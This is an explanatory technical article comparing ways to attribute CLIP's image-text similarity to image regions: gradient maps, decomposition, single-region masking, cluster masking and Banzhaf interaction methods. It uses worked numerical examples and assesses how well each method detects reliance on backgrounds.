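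CLIP's score uses only the class token's final vector, so the reversed maps don't show that CLIP prefers the background, which is how Li and colleagues interpret them. Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *gScoreCAM* that the gradients in the last layer are zero everywhere except at the class token, which is why Grad-CAM has to use the layer before. Training therefore never adjusts the final patch vectors to match a text, and their resemblance to one is a by-product. In the noise experiments by Singla and colleagues, CLIP ViT-B/32 depended more on the object than on the rest of the picture, although its patch–text maps are also reversed.

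Zawish and Davy's rule for Waterbirds treats the less closely matching patches as the bird. The reversal gives this rule some support, because Li and colleagues found the same pattern using object outlines.

Newer methods still use the final patch vectors. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, compare them with the final vector of each word, average the maps over 25 shifted copies of the picture, and set every value below a threshold to the minimum. The resulting maps locate objects well. However, CLIP's score doesn't use the final vectors of the patches or the individual words, and the threshold may erase weaker responses to the scenery, which a study of spurious reliance would need.

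### Using the values that the class token collects

*Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) introduced MaskCLIP, which uses vectors closer to the score, namely the patches' value vectors in the last attention layer. It drops the queries and keys, passes each patch's value vector through the remaining layers, and compares the result with the text. It was designed to segment images without training on outlines, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026).

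A patch's value vector can influence the score, but MaskCLIP leaves out the attention weight, which sets how much of that vector reaches the class token. Suppose a sky patch has a match of 0.30 with the text and an attention weight of 0.001, while a patch on the duck has a match of 0.10 and a weight of 0.05. The sky patch is brighter in MaskCLIP's map, although it contributes only 0.0003 to the score and the duck patch contributes 0.005. This may be one reason for the noise that *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) describes in MaskCLIP's maps.

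### Deriving Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP adds gradients and attention to the value vectors. Its derivation starts from the class token's state after the last layer, which is the sum of its earlier state $x$ and what it has just collected through attention, $o$. If $L$ stands for the remaining steps to the image vector, then

$$F_I = L(o + x) \approx L(o) + L(x)$$

The approximation treats $L$ as linear. In a standard vision transformer these steps include normalization and a feed-forward block, neither of which is linear. Applying the same step to $x$, and to each earlier layer in turn, gives a sum over layers:

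$$F_I \approx \sum_t L(o^{(t)}) + L(x_{start})$$

The similarity score then also splits into one part per layer. For the last layer, Zhao and colleagues approximate that part as a weighted sum of the channels of $o$. They choose the weights so that this sum has the same gradient as the score, which makes each weight equal to the gradient itself:

$$w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o[c]}$$

A channel gets a large weight if a small change in it would change the score a lot. Since $o$ is the sum of the value vectors $v_i$ weighted by the attention $a_i$, one can substitute that sum and regroup it by patch:

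$$s \approx \sum_i \left(a_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\right)$$

The bracket is the approximate contribution of patch $i$. But the softmax gives almost all the attention to a few patches, and a map built from $a_i$ would look much like the raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace $a_i$ with $\lambda_i$, the product of query and key rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If three patches have attention inputs of 10, 8 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, while the looser weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The final map is

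$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\right)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

The looser weights make the map easier to read, but its values no longer add up to the score. In the example, the second patch's weight rises from about an eighth of the first patch's to three quarters of it. ReLU also sets negative values to zero, so a lawn that lowers the "duck" score looks the same as a region that doesn't affect it.

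CLIP's attention layers have several heads, which compute separate attention weights from different channels, but Grad-ECLIP runs the attention with a single head. Zhao and colleagues chose this because maps computed with all the heads also highlighted the object's surroundings. They suggest that separate heads help the model encode context. If so, the single-head map may hide any reliance CLIP has on the background, so someone looking for spurious reliance has reason to compute both maps.

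Grad-ECLIP also uses only the last layer, because adding earlier layers made the maps noisier and worsened their results in tests that delete and insert pixels. In those tests, Grad-ECLIP did better overall than the other methods Zhao and colleagues compared, including MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery.

M2IB, introduced in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), finds its weights by optimization. It adds noise to the features inside the encoder and learns how much noise each location can tolerate while the image still matches the text. Locations that must stay free of noise appear bright in the resulting map. The size of the bright area depends partly on how strongly the settings favour noise over a good match, and Zhao and colleagues consider these settings an obstacle to wider use.

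### Splitting the image vector into a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, obtain a sum over patches without Grad-ECLIP's approximations. Every attention layer and feed-forward block adds its output to the class token's running state. The final state is therefore the starting state plus everything the layers added. With $P$ for the projection into the shared space, $A^l$ for the output of attention layer $l$ at the class token and $B^l$ for that of the feed-forward block,

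$$F_I = P z_{cls}^{0} + \sum_l P A^l + \sum_l P B^l$$

Each attention output is itself a sum over heads $h$ and tokens $i$, so the contribution of one patch is

$$c_i = \sum_{l,h} P\, \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $z_i^{l-1}$ the state of the patch's token before the layer, and $W$ the matrix that a head applies to it. The product of $c_i$ with the text vector, divided by the lengths of the image and text vectors, is the patch's share of the cosine.

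This sum is exact for a given picture. The normalization before the projection divides by a number that depends on the whole state, so Gandelsman and colleagues calculate that number once for the picture and hold it fixed. The step is then linear apart from a constant, which they divide equally among the terms. The sum uses CLIP's real attention weights and all its heads, and it keeps negative contributions.

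But the heatmap shows only the patch terms, leaving out the starting state, the feed-forward blocks and the class token's contribution to itself. To see how much the feed-forward terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet pictures. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 70.2 to 67.0 percent for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and by less than two points for two larger models. Replacing the class token's contribution to itself lowered accuracy by about one point. The omitted terms are thus small on average, though they could still matter for a particular picture.

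The decomposition also counts only direct contributions. Almost all of them come from the last four attention layers, and replacing those of earlier layers with their averages barely changed accuracy. But the earlier layers still shape the tokens that the last four use. If an early layer copies information about the pond into a token on the duck, and a late layer passes it to the class token, the decomposition attributes that information to the duck's position.

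An exact sum lets one subtract the map for one text from the map for another. In the earlier example, the picture scored 0.30 for "duck" and 0.27 for "goose". The difference between the two maps, together with the omitted terms, adds up to exactly the 0.03 gap. A water patch that contributes 0.002 to both scores contributes nothing to the gap.

### Naming what the heads contribute

One can also group the same terms by head. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, describes each head in words. It starts with 3,498 sentences generated by ChatGPT and picks the one whose text vector accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images. It then removes that vector's direction from the outputs and the remaining text vectors, and repeats the search. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colour, counting or shape. For one head in ViT-L/14, the top descriptions were settings,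 including "Tranquil boating on a lake".

For a test on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues used the descriptions to pick out the heads for geographic location and setting, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts.

| Worst-group accuracy | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
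|---|---|---|---|
| With all heads | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Without ten random heads (best of five attempts) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Without the location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

This is good evidence that the heads carry background information that affects the predictions, at least in ViT-L/14. Removing random heads, the control, accounted for 10 points of that model's 25-point gain. The gains in the other two models were only 5 to 6 points above the control.

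Removing a head may also remove more than the background. Gandelsman and colleagues found no single theme for many heads, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that CLIP has too few heads for each to represent only one concept. Even a head that represented only settings would supply core information for "a duck on a lake".

### Where a patch's information came from

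All these maps place a contribution at a token's position, but the token may carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case. In large vision transformers, about 2 percent of patch tokens end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens appear mostly in background patches that look almost the same as their neighbours, such as patches of clear sky.

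Darcet and colleagues tested what high-norm tokens contain in DINOv2, a successor to DINO, by training simple classifiers on a single token per picture. On CUB, the dataset that supplies the birds for Waterbirds, the classifiers identified the species 18.6 percent of the time from an ordinary patch token and 84.9 percent of the time from a high-norm token. A patch's position and pixels were harder to predict from a high-norm token. Darcet and colleagues interpret this as the network reusing patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole picture.

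OpenCLIP models have such tokens too, and the class token attends to them strongly. A patch of sky that is bright in the map for "duck" may therefore contain information about the duck. Someone measuring how much of the map falls on the background would record spurious reliance where there may be none.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where those neurons were active, they could move the tokens to any patch, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. When they moved the high-norm activations to an extra token outside the image, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent, but switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20 percent. The prediction therefore depends on the stored information but not on its position in the image.

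Darcet and colleagues propose training models with such extra tokens, called registers, from the start. This removes the bright spots, but a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2 models with registers and blocked the class token's attention to the registers in the last layer. This hardly changed the layer's output in small models but changed it a great deal in large ones. For one picture, the output based on patches alone was almost unrelated to the full output (cosine −0.009), so the clean map over the patches described very little of what that layer passed on.

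Lappe and Giese found a similar problem in models without registers, because the class token carries information forward from earlier layers. They did not test CLIP, but their finding is relevant to any map that uses only the last layer, including Grad-ECLIP. The decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues includes what the class token collected in earlier layers, but it cannot show where a patch's token got its information.

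### Contributions and the effect of removal

Even if every token carried only its own patch's information, a patch's contribution would not show how the score would change without it. Suppose the class token attends to just two patches, one on the duck with a weight of 0.6 and one on the water with a weight of 0.4, and each has a match of 0.30 with the text. They contribute 0.18 and 0.12 to a score of 0.30. Blocking attention to the water makes the softmax give the duck patch the full weight, so the score stays at 0.30, even though the water had contributed 40 percent of it.

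Hiding a region can even raise the score when the region's contribution was positive. If the water's match is only 0.10, it contributes 0.04 to a total of 0.22, but hiding it raises the score to 0.30. Gradients don't solve this, because they describe the effect of very small changes, and hiding the water is a large one. To find out whether CLIP needs the water to recognize the duck, one has to hide the water and score the picture again.

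## Masking one region at a time

The basic masking experiment compares two scores. If $s$ is the score of the complete photograph and $s_{-R}$ its score after one hides a region $R$, such as the water around the duck, the importance of the region is the drop

$$\Delta_R = s - s_{-R}$$

A positive drop means that the region raised the score, and a negative drop means that it lowered it. Hiding the region is the hard part, because the image encoder requires a complete rectangle of pixels. Other pixels have to replace the water, so the drop includes the effect of the replacement as well as the loss of the water.

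### Ways of hiding a region

| Method | What the encoder receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or average-colour fill | A flat patch | The patch looks like an object or pattern |
| Blur | A smeared version of the region | Much of the content remains recognizable |
| Noise | The region with random speckle | A model that tolerates noise may still use the region |
| Generated content | A plausible substitute | The generator may put the hidden thing back |
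| Dropped tokens | Fewer patches | The model trained only on complete pictures |
| Blocked attention | All patches, some of them unreadable | The result depends on which layers one blocks |

Blurring a region or adding noise to it keeps the picture fairly natural because only part of the region's content is removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that these methods therefore measure only how sensitive the model is to small disturbances. If blurring the pond leaves the duck score unchanged, CLIP may be ignoring the pond, or it may still recognize the pond through the blur. Filling the region with a flat colour removes all of its content but makes the picture less natural, since few photographs contain a sharp-edged grey rectangle.

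Vision transformers don't need a fill colour, because their attention layers accept any number of tokens. One can cut the picture into patches, add each patch's position to its token, and then delete the tokens for the water. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

Blocking attention to the hidden patches can produce the same image vector as deleting them. Setting every attention score for a hidden patch to minus infinity before the softmax gives that patch a weight of exactly zero. Doing this in every layer and for every token stops the visible tokens from receiving anything from the hidden ones. If attention is blocked in only some layers, the hidden patches can still affect the image vector through the others.

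Both methods can only hide whole patches. When a region's edge runs through a patch, the experimenter has to decide whether to hide it, and hiding it may remove a strip of the duck along with the water.

### When the replacement changes the prediction

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the effect of the replacement "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They hid 16 × 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer. Both models had trained on ImageNet labels. When parts of a flatworm picture were blacked out, the ResNet-50 classified it as a "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of black squares fairly closely resembles, or as a "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black.

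When half of the patches were hidden at random, the ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were hidden first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were only loosely related to the original ones, if at all. The transformer kept its original prediction much more often, and when its prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the original.

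This bias can make an attribution map uninformative. LIME, an attribution method, hides many random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest overlapped between colours only slightly more than random choices would. Hiding those regions also changed the model's predictions about as fast as hiding random ones. A useful control for any masking study is therefore to hide random regions of the same size and compare the drops in score.

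The main comparison changes both the network and how regions are masked, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with black squares. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Part of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from its architecture. CLIP models with transformer encoders may share this advantage, but the result doesn't establish that, because they train on captions and the tested transformer was trained on class labels.

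Transformers aren't immune either. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of one scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. To measure the bias across a dataset, they compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If $p'_c$ is the share of masked pictures that the model assigns to class $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of complete ones, the bias is

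$$D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'_c \log\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a model classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90 percent of the masked ones. The bias is then $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. Some of that shift could be legitimate, since random masking sometimes hides the tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked. The measure also misses errors that balance out, so the bias would be zero if masking changed as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy.

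The remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its class scores $z$ with a linear function, $Wz+b$. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked picture matches the original prediction for the complete one. MCal takes little compute, and it often reduced the measured bias as much as retraining the model did.

This target is a little worrying for studies of spurious reliance, though. If a model relies on the scenery, its scores should change when the scenery disappears, but MCal learns to undo changes that are common across the masked pictures. It would also need refitting for every new list of CLIP prompts. A simpler precaution is to measure the drop for a foil such as "goose" too, which cancels any effect the fill has on both scores. This doesn't help when the fill resembles one of the two objects.

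### The shape of the hole

A mask that follows an object's edge leaves a hole in the shape of the object. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of sunglasses, which are still easy to guess when painted over in black. To separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the colour, they masked the objects in ImageNet pictures and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy. They then cut each mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour, but its shape no longer reveals what the object is.

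Breaking the mask also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking, which keeps the hidden area out of each layer's computation. This is probably because the intact filled mask had already helped the model identify the object. The fill colour also affected predictions. With black fill, the model often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture.

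The arrangement of the masked patches can matter more than their content. The table shows accuracy for the same ResNet-50, averaged over increasing amounts of masking.

| Method | Accuracy, random patches first | Accuracy, most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| Grey fill | 24.0% | 37.4% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% |

Hiding the most important patches should harm the model's predictions the most, and it does with layer masking. When the hidden patches are filled with black or grey instead, hiding random patches does more harm, probably because the scattered squares look like a maze while the important patches form one solid block.

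CLIP is subject to both effects. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took the regions that people had outlined in ADE20K, a set of densely labelled scenes, blanked everything outside each region and asked CLIP to name the region. The resulting segmentation had a mean IoU of only 20.1 percent. When they instead gave the correct labels to outlines from a segmentation program, the mean IoU was 66.5 percent, so CLIP's naming was the weak point.

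The blank pixels explain only part of this failure. The crops also lacked context, and ADE20K has near-synonyms such as "chair" and "armchair" as separate classes. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of blank patches more directly by replacing their tokens with learned ones, which improved the results considerably without changing CLIP's weights. Some of the improvement may come from what the new tokens learned about the task, but it still suggests that blank patches interfere with CLIP. Leaving the background in place worked even worse than blanking it, so blanking did remove some distraction.

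In *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe blanking out a plane so that CLIP can classify the sky around it. The plane-shaped hole still evokes "plane", and CLIP has trouble recognizing the sky. They improve the classification by replacing some of the blank area's tokens with the full image's class token. This makes sense for naming regions but would spoil an attribution experiment, because the class token carries information about the plane.

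In the duck photograph, a grey mask shaped like the duck could keep the score high and make the duck seem less important than it is. A rectangular mask would hide the duck's outline but also cover some of the water.

### Masking objects and scoring scene captions

In an early masking study of CLIP, *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) tested whether the model recognizes a place by the objects in it. They gave the model two captions for each picture, one listing objects and the other naming the scene. They then used an object detector to find the objects mentioned in the first caption and covered them with grey boxes.

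The pictures came from two datasets, ADE20K and HL1K. For ADE20K, the scene captions came from templates such as "this is a bedroom", and the object captions were transcripts of people describing the picture aloud. HL1K is a new set of 1,000 photographs with people in them. Its scene captions were crowd workers' answers to the question "Where is the picture taken?", and its object captions came from COCO.

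| Pictures | Preference for the scene caption, complete picture | Preference for the scene caption, objects masked |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 44.4% | 25.1% |
| HL1K | 4.3% | 28.8% |

Cafagna and colleagues report that masking the objects made CLIP favour the object captions more, and conclude that its recognition of scenes depends on which objects are visible. The ADE20K figures match this report, but in the HL1K figures masking made CLIP favour the object captions less. The HL1K result is what one would expect if CLIP simply checked the captions against the picture, since a caption about a batter should score lower when the batter is masked. Cafagna and colleagues could mask objects in only 10,788 of the 19,733 ADE20K pictures and 625 of the 1,000 HL1K pictures, so for both datasets the two columns may cover different sets of pictures.

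Their second test is more convincing. For each scene in HL1K, they identified its most typical objects. For example, 28 percent of the pictures with a skateboard showed a park. They then masked the one, two or three most typical objects, and the probability of the scene caption fell steadily. The test covers only 53 scenes, and masking more objects also covers more of the picture in grey. Grey boxes of the same size elsewhere in the picture would have shown how much of the fall came from hiding the objects.

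If the result holds, CLIP would be relying on incidental objects to recognize scenery, such as a skateboard for "the picture is taken in a park". The usual worry is that it relies on backgrounds to recognize objects.

### Removing one patch at a time

Dropping tokens avoids the grey boxes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which compared rectangles with exact outlines, removes each of a picture's 196 patches in turn and records the fall in the model's confidence in the correct class. It covers three ViT-B/16 models, none of them CLIP: one trained on ImageNet labels, DINO, and MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures.

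To judge whether a model relies on the surroundings, the study compares the patches outside the object's rectangle with those inside. One index divides the average fall outside by the average fall inside, and the other divides the largest fall outside by the largest inside. Values above 1 count as a sign of spurious reliance. The two can give different impressions of the same pictures. For correctly classified pictures, the model trained on labels had these averages:

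| Size of the object's rectangle | Index based on averages | Index based on the largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 patches | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 121–160 patches | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Reliance on the surroundings is weaker for small objects by the first index but stronger by the second. This is probably partly because a small object leaves more patches outside it. With more patches, one is more likely to have a large effect, which raises the second index, while the many patches with no effect pull down the average in the first. The second index is good at finding small, strong cues such as watermarks, which were the most influential patches in some pictures.

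*Token-Based Detection* also repeats the noise test of Singla and colleagues on 4,375 pictures. Dropping tokens and adding noise often disagreed on whether the ratio was above 1. They gave the same answer for 59.5 to 79.5 percent of the pictures, depending on the model and the index.

The two tests may also disagree because the noise test alters all the surroundings at once, while the token test removes single patches. Suppose an object covers 40 patches, and removing any one of them lowers the model's confidence by 0.002. Removing any one of the other 156 patches lowers it by 0.001. The index based on averages is 0.5, which indicates reliance on the object. If the effects add up, altering the whole background lowers confidence by 0.156, almost twice the 0.080 from altering the whole object. Both results are correct, because the object has more effect per patch but the background has more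 effect in total.

Single patches are also small, and removing the most influential one lowered confidence by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, depending on the model. A question about the water concerns all the patches that show water, so it makes sense to mask them together.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026, does this for CLIP. It needs no outlines or training. It first sorts the patches into clusters with k-means, which places $K$ centres among the patch vectors, assigns each patch to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The clusters depend only on the vectors, so patches of water on both sides of the duck can fall in the same cluster. Agarwal and colleagues use seven clusters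 and report that their test results change little between three and ten.

CCI then hides one cluster at a time by blocking attention. If $A(i,j)$ is the comparison of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, the new value for cluster $C_k$ is

$$\hat A_k(i,j) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is in } C_k \\ A(i,j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Agarwal and colleagues chose this over black patches, noise and blur because results with those fills depend on the fill. The class token's new final state gives a new score $s_k$. The last step divides each cluster's drop by the sum of all the drops:

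$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Every patch in a cluster receives the cluster's weight, and together the weights form the heatmap.

Suppose the duck photograph scores 0.30 and has three clusters, one each for the bird, the water and the sky.

| Masked cluster | New score | Drop | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Water | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
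| Sky | 0.31 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

The drops add up to 0.07, and dividing each drop by that total gives the region's weight. The bird matters most and the water helps a little. The sky has a negative weight because the picture matches "a photo of a duck" slightly better without it.

Dividing by the sum of the drops makes the weights unstable when positive and negative drops nearly cancel. If masking the bird gives 0.27 and masking either the water or the sky gives 0.31, the drops are 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01. Their sum is 0.01, so the weights are 3, −1 and −1. If masking the water gives 0.33 instead, the drops become 0.03, −0.03 and −0.01, their sum is −0.01, and the weights are −3, 3 and 1. The bird's drop hasn't changed, but its weight has gone from the most positive to the most negative, and the heatmap now highlights the water and the sky. If the drops cancel exactly, the weights are undefined.

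Normalizing also hides the size of the effect. Drops of 0.006, 0.002 and −0.001 would produce the same weights as the drops in the table, even though masking would barely change the score. Publishing the raw drops next to the heatmap would solve both problems.

A large cluster can also have most of the map's total heat because it covers more patches. If the bird covers 20 patches and the water 100, the bird's total heat is about 17 ($20 \times 0.86$) and the water's is about 29 ($100 \times 0.29$), even though masking the bird lowers the score three times as much. This matters when measuring the share of heat that falls on the background.

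Agarwal and colleagues apply CCI to photographs of cars in water from NICO, a dataset of objects in varied settings. The map highlights the car when CLIP answers "car", and the water and sky when CLIP answers "ship". These are selected examples from classes on which CLIP does unusually badly. CCI also did better than older methods in the usual deletion and insertion tests.

### Every layer or only the last

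The paper and its supplement describe the masking differently. According to the main text, CCI blocks attention "at every transformer layer and head", but according to the supplement, it does so only in the final transformer block and therefore doesn't need $K+1$ passes through the network. Both methods are workable, but they measure different things.

Masking patches in every layer stops them from influencing any other token, which amounts to dropping them. If the mask applies only in the final block, the earlier blocks still process the whole image. By the final block, the class token has already collected information about the water, and the tokens on the duck may contain some too, so masking the water patches there doesn't remove that information.

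As a simplified example, suppose the water contributes 0.12 to the score of 0.30. In the final block, the class token gets 0.05 of this from the water patches and 0.04 from duck patches that have absorbed information about the water. It got the other 0.03 in earlier blocks. If one ignores how the softmax redistributes attention, masking the water in every layer lowers the score to 0.18, while masking it only in the final block lowers it to 0.25. The second method would miss more than half of the reliance on the water. It would also attribute 0.04 of that reliance to the duck, because masking the duck patches removes the water information they carry.

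Masking a region only in the final block can also make it look more important than it is. Darcet and colleagues found that large transformers store information about the whole picture in a few background patches. If such a patch lies in the sky, masking the sky in the final block could remove information about the duck and make the sky look important. Masking from the first layer onwards prevents the sky patches from passing on anything they have stored, and the network may be able to use other patches for storage instead.

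The argument for masking only the final block is that it is faster. With seven clusters and the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, masking in every layer requires eight full passes, or 96 layer computations. Masking only in the final block requires one full pass and seven repeats of that block, or 19 layer computations. The supplement cites this reduction in comparing CCI's speed with that of the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues.

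The same passage compares the two methods on Waterbirds pictures that CLIP misclassified. CCI put an average of 0.16 of its heat on the background, and the decomposition put 0.04 there. Agarwal and colleagues treat CCI's larger share as an improvement, but it is one only if the background caused the errors. Running CCI both ways on the same pictures would show how much the choice of layers affects such figures.

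### What single removals miss

Masking one region at a time, even perfectly, can understate the importance of regions that show the same thing. Suppose the photograph shows two ducks and scores 0.30. Masking either duck alone lowers the score by only 0.01, to 0.29, because the other duck is still visible. Masking both might lower it by 0.10, to 0.20.

The same can happen with a duck and the water around it, if either is enough for CLIP to recognize the scene. Both would then look unimportant, and a study could miss strong spurious reliance on the water. *Token-Based Detection* acknowledges that its scores leave out such interactions between patches. The number of clusters in CCI also matters, because if k-means splits the pond in two, each half can substitute for the other. Detecting such substitutes requires hiding several regions at once.

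## Masking combinations of regions and words

Suppose CLIP's score for "a photo of a duck" is 0.3 when the duck, the water, or both are visible, and 0.1 when neither is. Masking only the duck or only the water then leaves the score at 0.3.

### Dividing the credit between regions

Game theory offers ways to share out the 0.2 that the two regions bring. The regions become players in a game, and $\nu(M)$ is the score with only the regions in $M$ visible. A region's value is a weighted average of what it adds to each combination $T$ of the other regions:

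$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} w_T\,[\nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T)]$$

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for the two best-known versions. With $n$ regions, the Banzhaf value gives every combination the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. The Shapley value gives a combination $T$ of $t$ regions the weight $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{t}\right)$, so every size of combination has the same total weight.

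The duck adds 0.2 with the water hidden and nothing with the water visible. Its Banzhaf value is therefore $(0.2+0)/2 = 0.1$, and so is the water's. Two regions that each added 0.1 independently would have the same values. The interaction between them distinguishes the two cases:

$$\nu(\text{both}) - \nu(\text{duck}) - \nu(\text{water}) + \nu(\text{neither}) = 0.3-0.3-0.3+0.1 = -0.2$$

The interaction is 0 for independent regions. A negative interaction means the regions can partly replace each other, and a positive one means they add more to the score together than their separate effects combined. If the score were 0.3 with both regions visible and 0.1 otherwise, the interaction would be +0.2.

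With two regions, the Shapley value is also 0.1. The two values differ if the photograph shows three ducks and any one of them is enough for the full 0.2. Each duck then adds 0.2 only when the other two are hidden. That case has a weight of 1/4 in the Banzhaf value and 1/3 in the Shapley value, so each duck's Banzhaf value is 0.05 and its Shapley value is about 0.067. The three Shapley values add up to the full 0.2, as Shapley values always do, while the Banzhaf values add up to 0.15.

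Redundancy lowers both kinds of value. If a pond consists of ten patches and any one of them is enough, each patch has a Banzhaf value of only 0.0004. *PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a fast way to rank regions, warns that averaging over combinations may dilute the importance of correlated regions in this way.

Pictures with most of their regions hidden look unnatural, so one may want to give more weight to lightly masked ones. The weighted Banzhaf value does this by keeping each of the other regions visible with probability $p$, which is 0.5 in the ordinary version. At $p=0.7$, the duck's value falls to

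$$0.3\times 0.2 + 0.7\times 0 = 0.06$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the value approaches 0, the drop from masking the duck alone. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches 0.2, the amount the duck adds on its own. Staying close to natural pictures therefore makes redundant regions look less important. The interaction in this example is −0.2 for every $p$, which is a good reason to report it too.

### How FIxLIP works

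*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies this game to CLIP and SigLIP models. Its method, FIxLIP, treats both image patches and text tokens (words or pieces of words) as players. It hides a patch by filling it with a flat colour, which for CLIP is the average colour, and hides a token by blocking attention to it. $\nu(M)$ is now the similarity score between the masked image and the masked text.

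FIxLIP approximates these scores with a constant, one number for each player and one for each pair:

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

In the duck and water example, a constant of 0.1, a value of 0.2 for each region and −0.2 for the pair reproduce all four scores exactly. A real picture has far more combinations than coefficients. CLIP ViT-B/32 uses 49 patches, so with a caption of 20 tokens there are $2^{69}$ possible masks, or about $6\times10^{20}$, and 2,416 coefficients. FIxLIP chooses the coefficients that minimize

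$$F_p = \sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\left(\nu(M)-\hat\nu(M)\right)^2$$

This is the expected squared error when each of the $n$ players stays visible with probability $p$. Baniecki and colleagues call it $p$-faithfulness, although a lower value means a better fit. In the two-region example, the complete picture has a weight of 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.49 at $p=0.7$.

The coefficients also give an ordinary heatmap, in which player $i$ has the value $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$, its weighted Banzhaf value in the approximation. For the duck, this is $0.2 - 0.7\times0.2$, which is again 0.06.

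Masking the words complicates such a heatmap. If the caption is "a duck on a lake" and the word "duck" is hidden, the water becomes core to the remaining text. A water patch's value averages over this shortened caption and others, so it mixes the patch's core and incidental roles. The interactions separate these roles, because the patch has one number with "duck" and another with "lake". To explain the score of one fixed caption, one could also mask only the image.

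### What the method costs

Scoring all $10^{20}$ masks is infeasible, so FIxLIP scores a sample. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so FIxLIP can encode each masked image and each masked text once, then score every image-text pair. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores per explanation. With 49 patches and 20 tokens, their default settings produce these scores from about 3,550 masked images and 590 masked texts, which takes about 4,100 encodings.

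This shortcut requires drawing the image masks and text masks independently, which the Banzhaf weights allow. Baniecki and colleagues do not know whether the Shapley weights can be split in the same way. The shortcut made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

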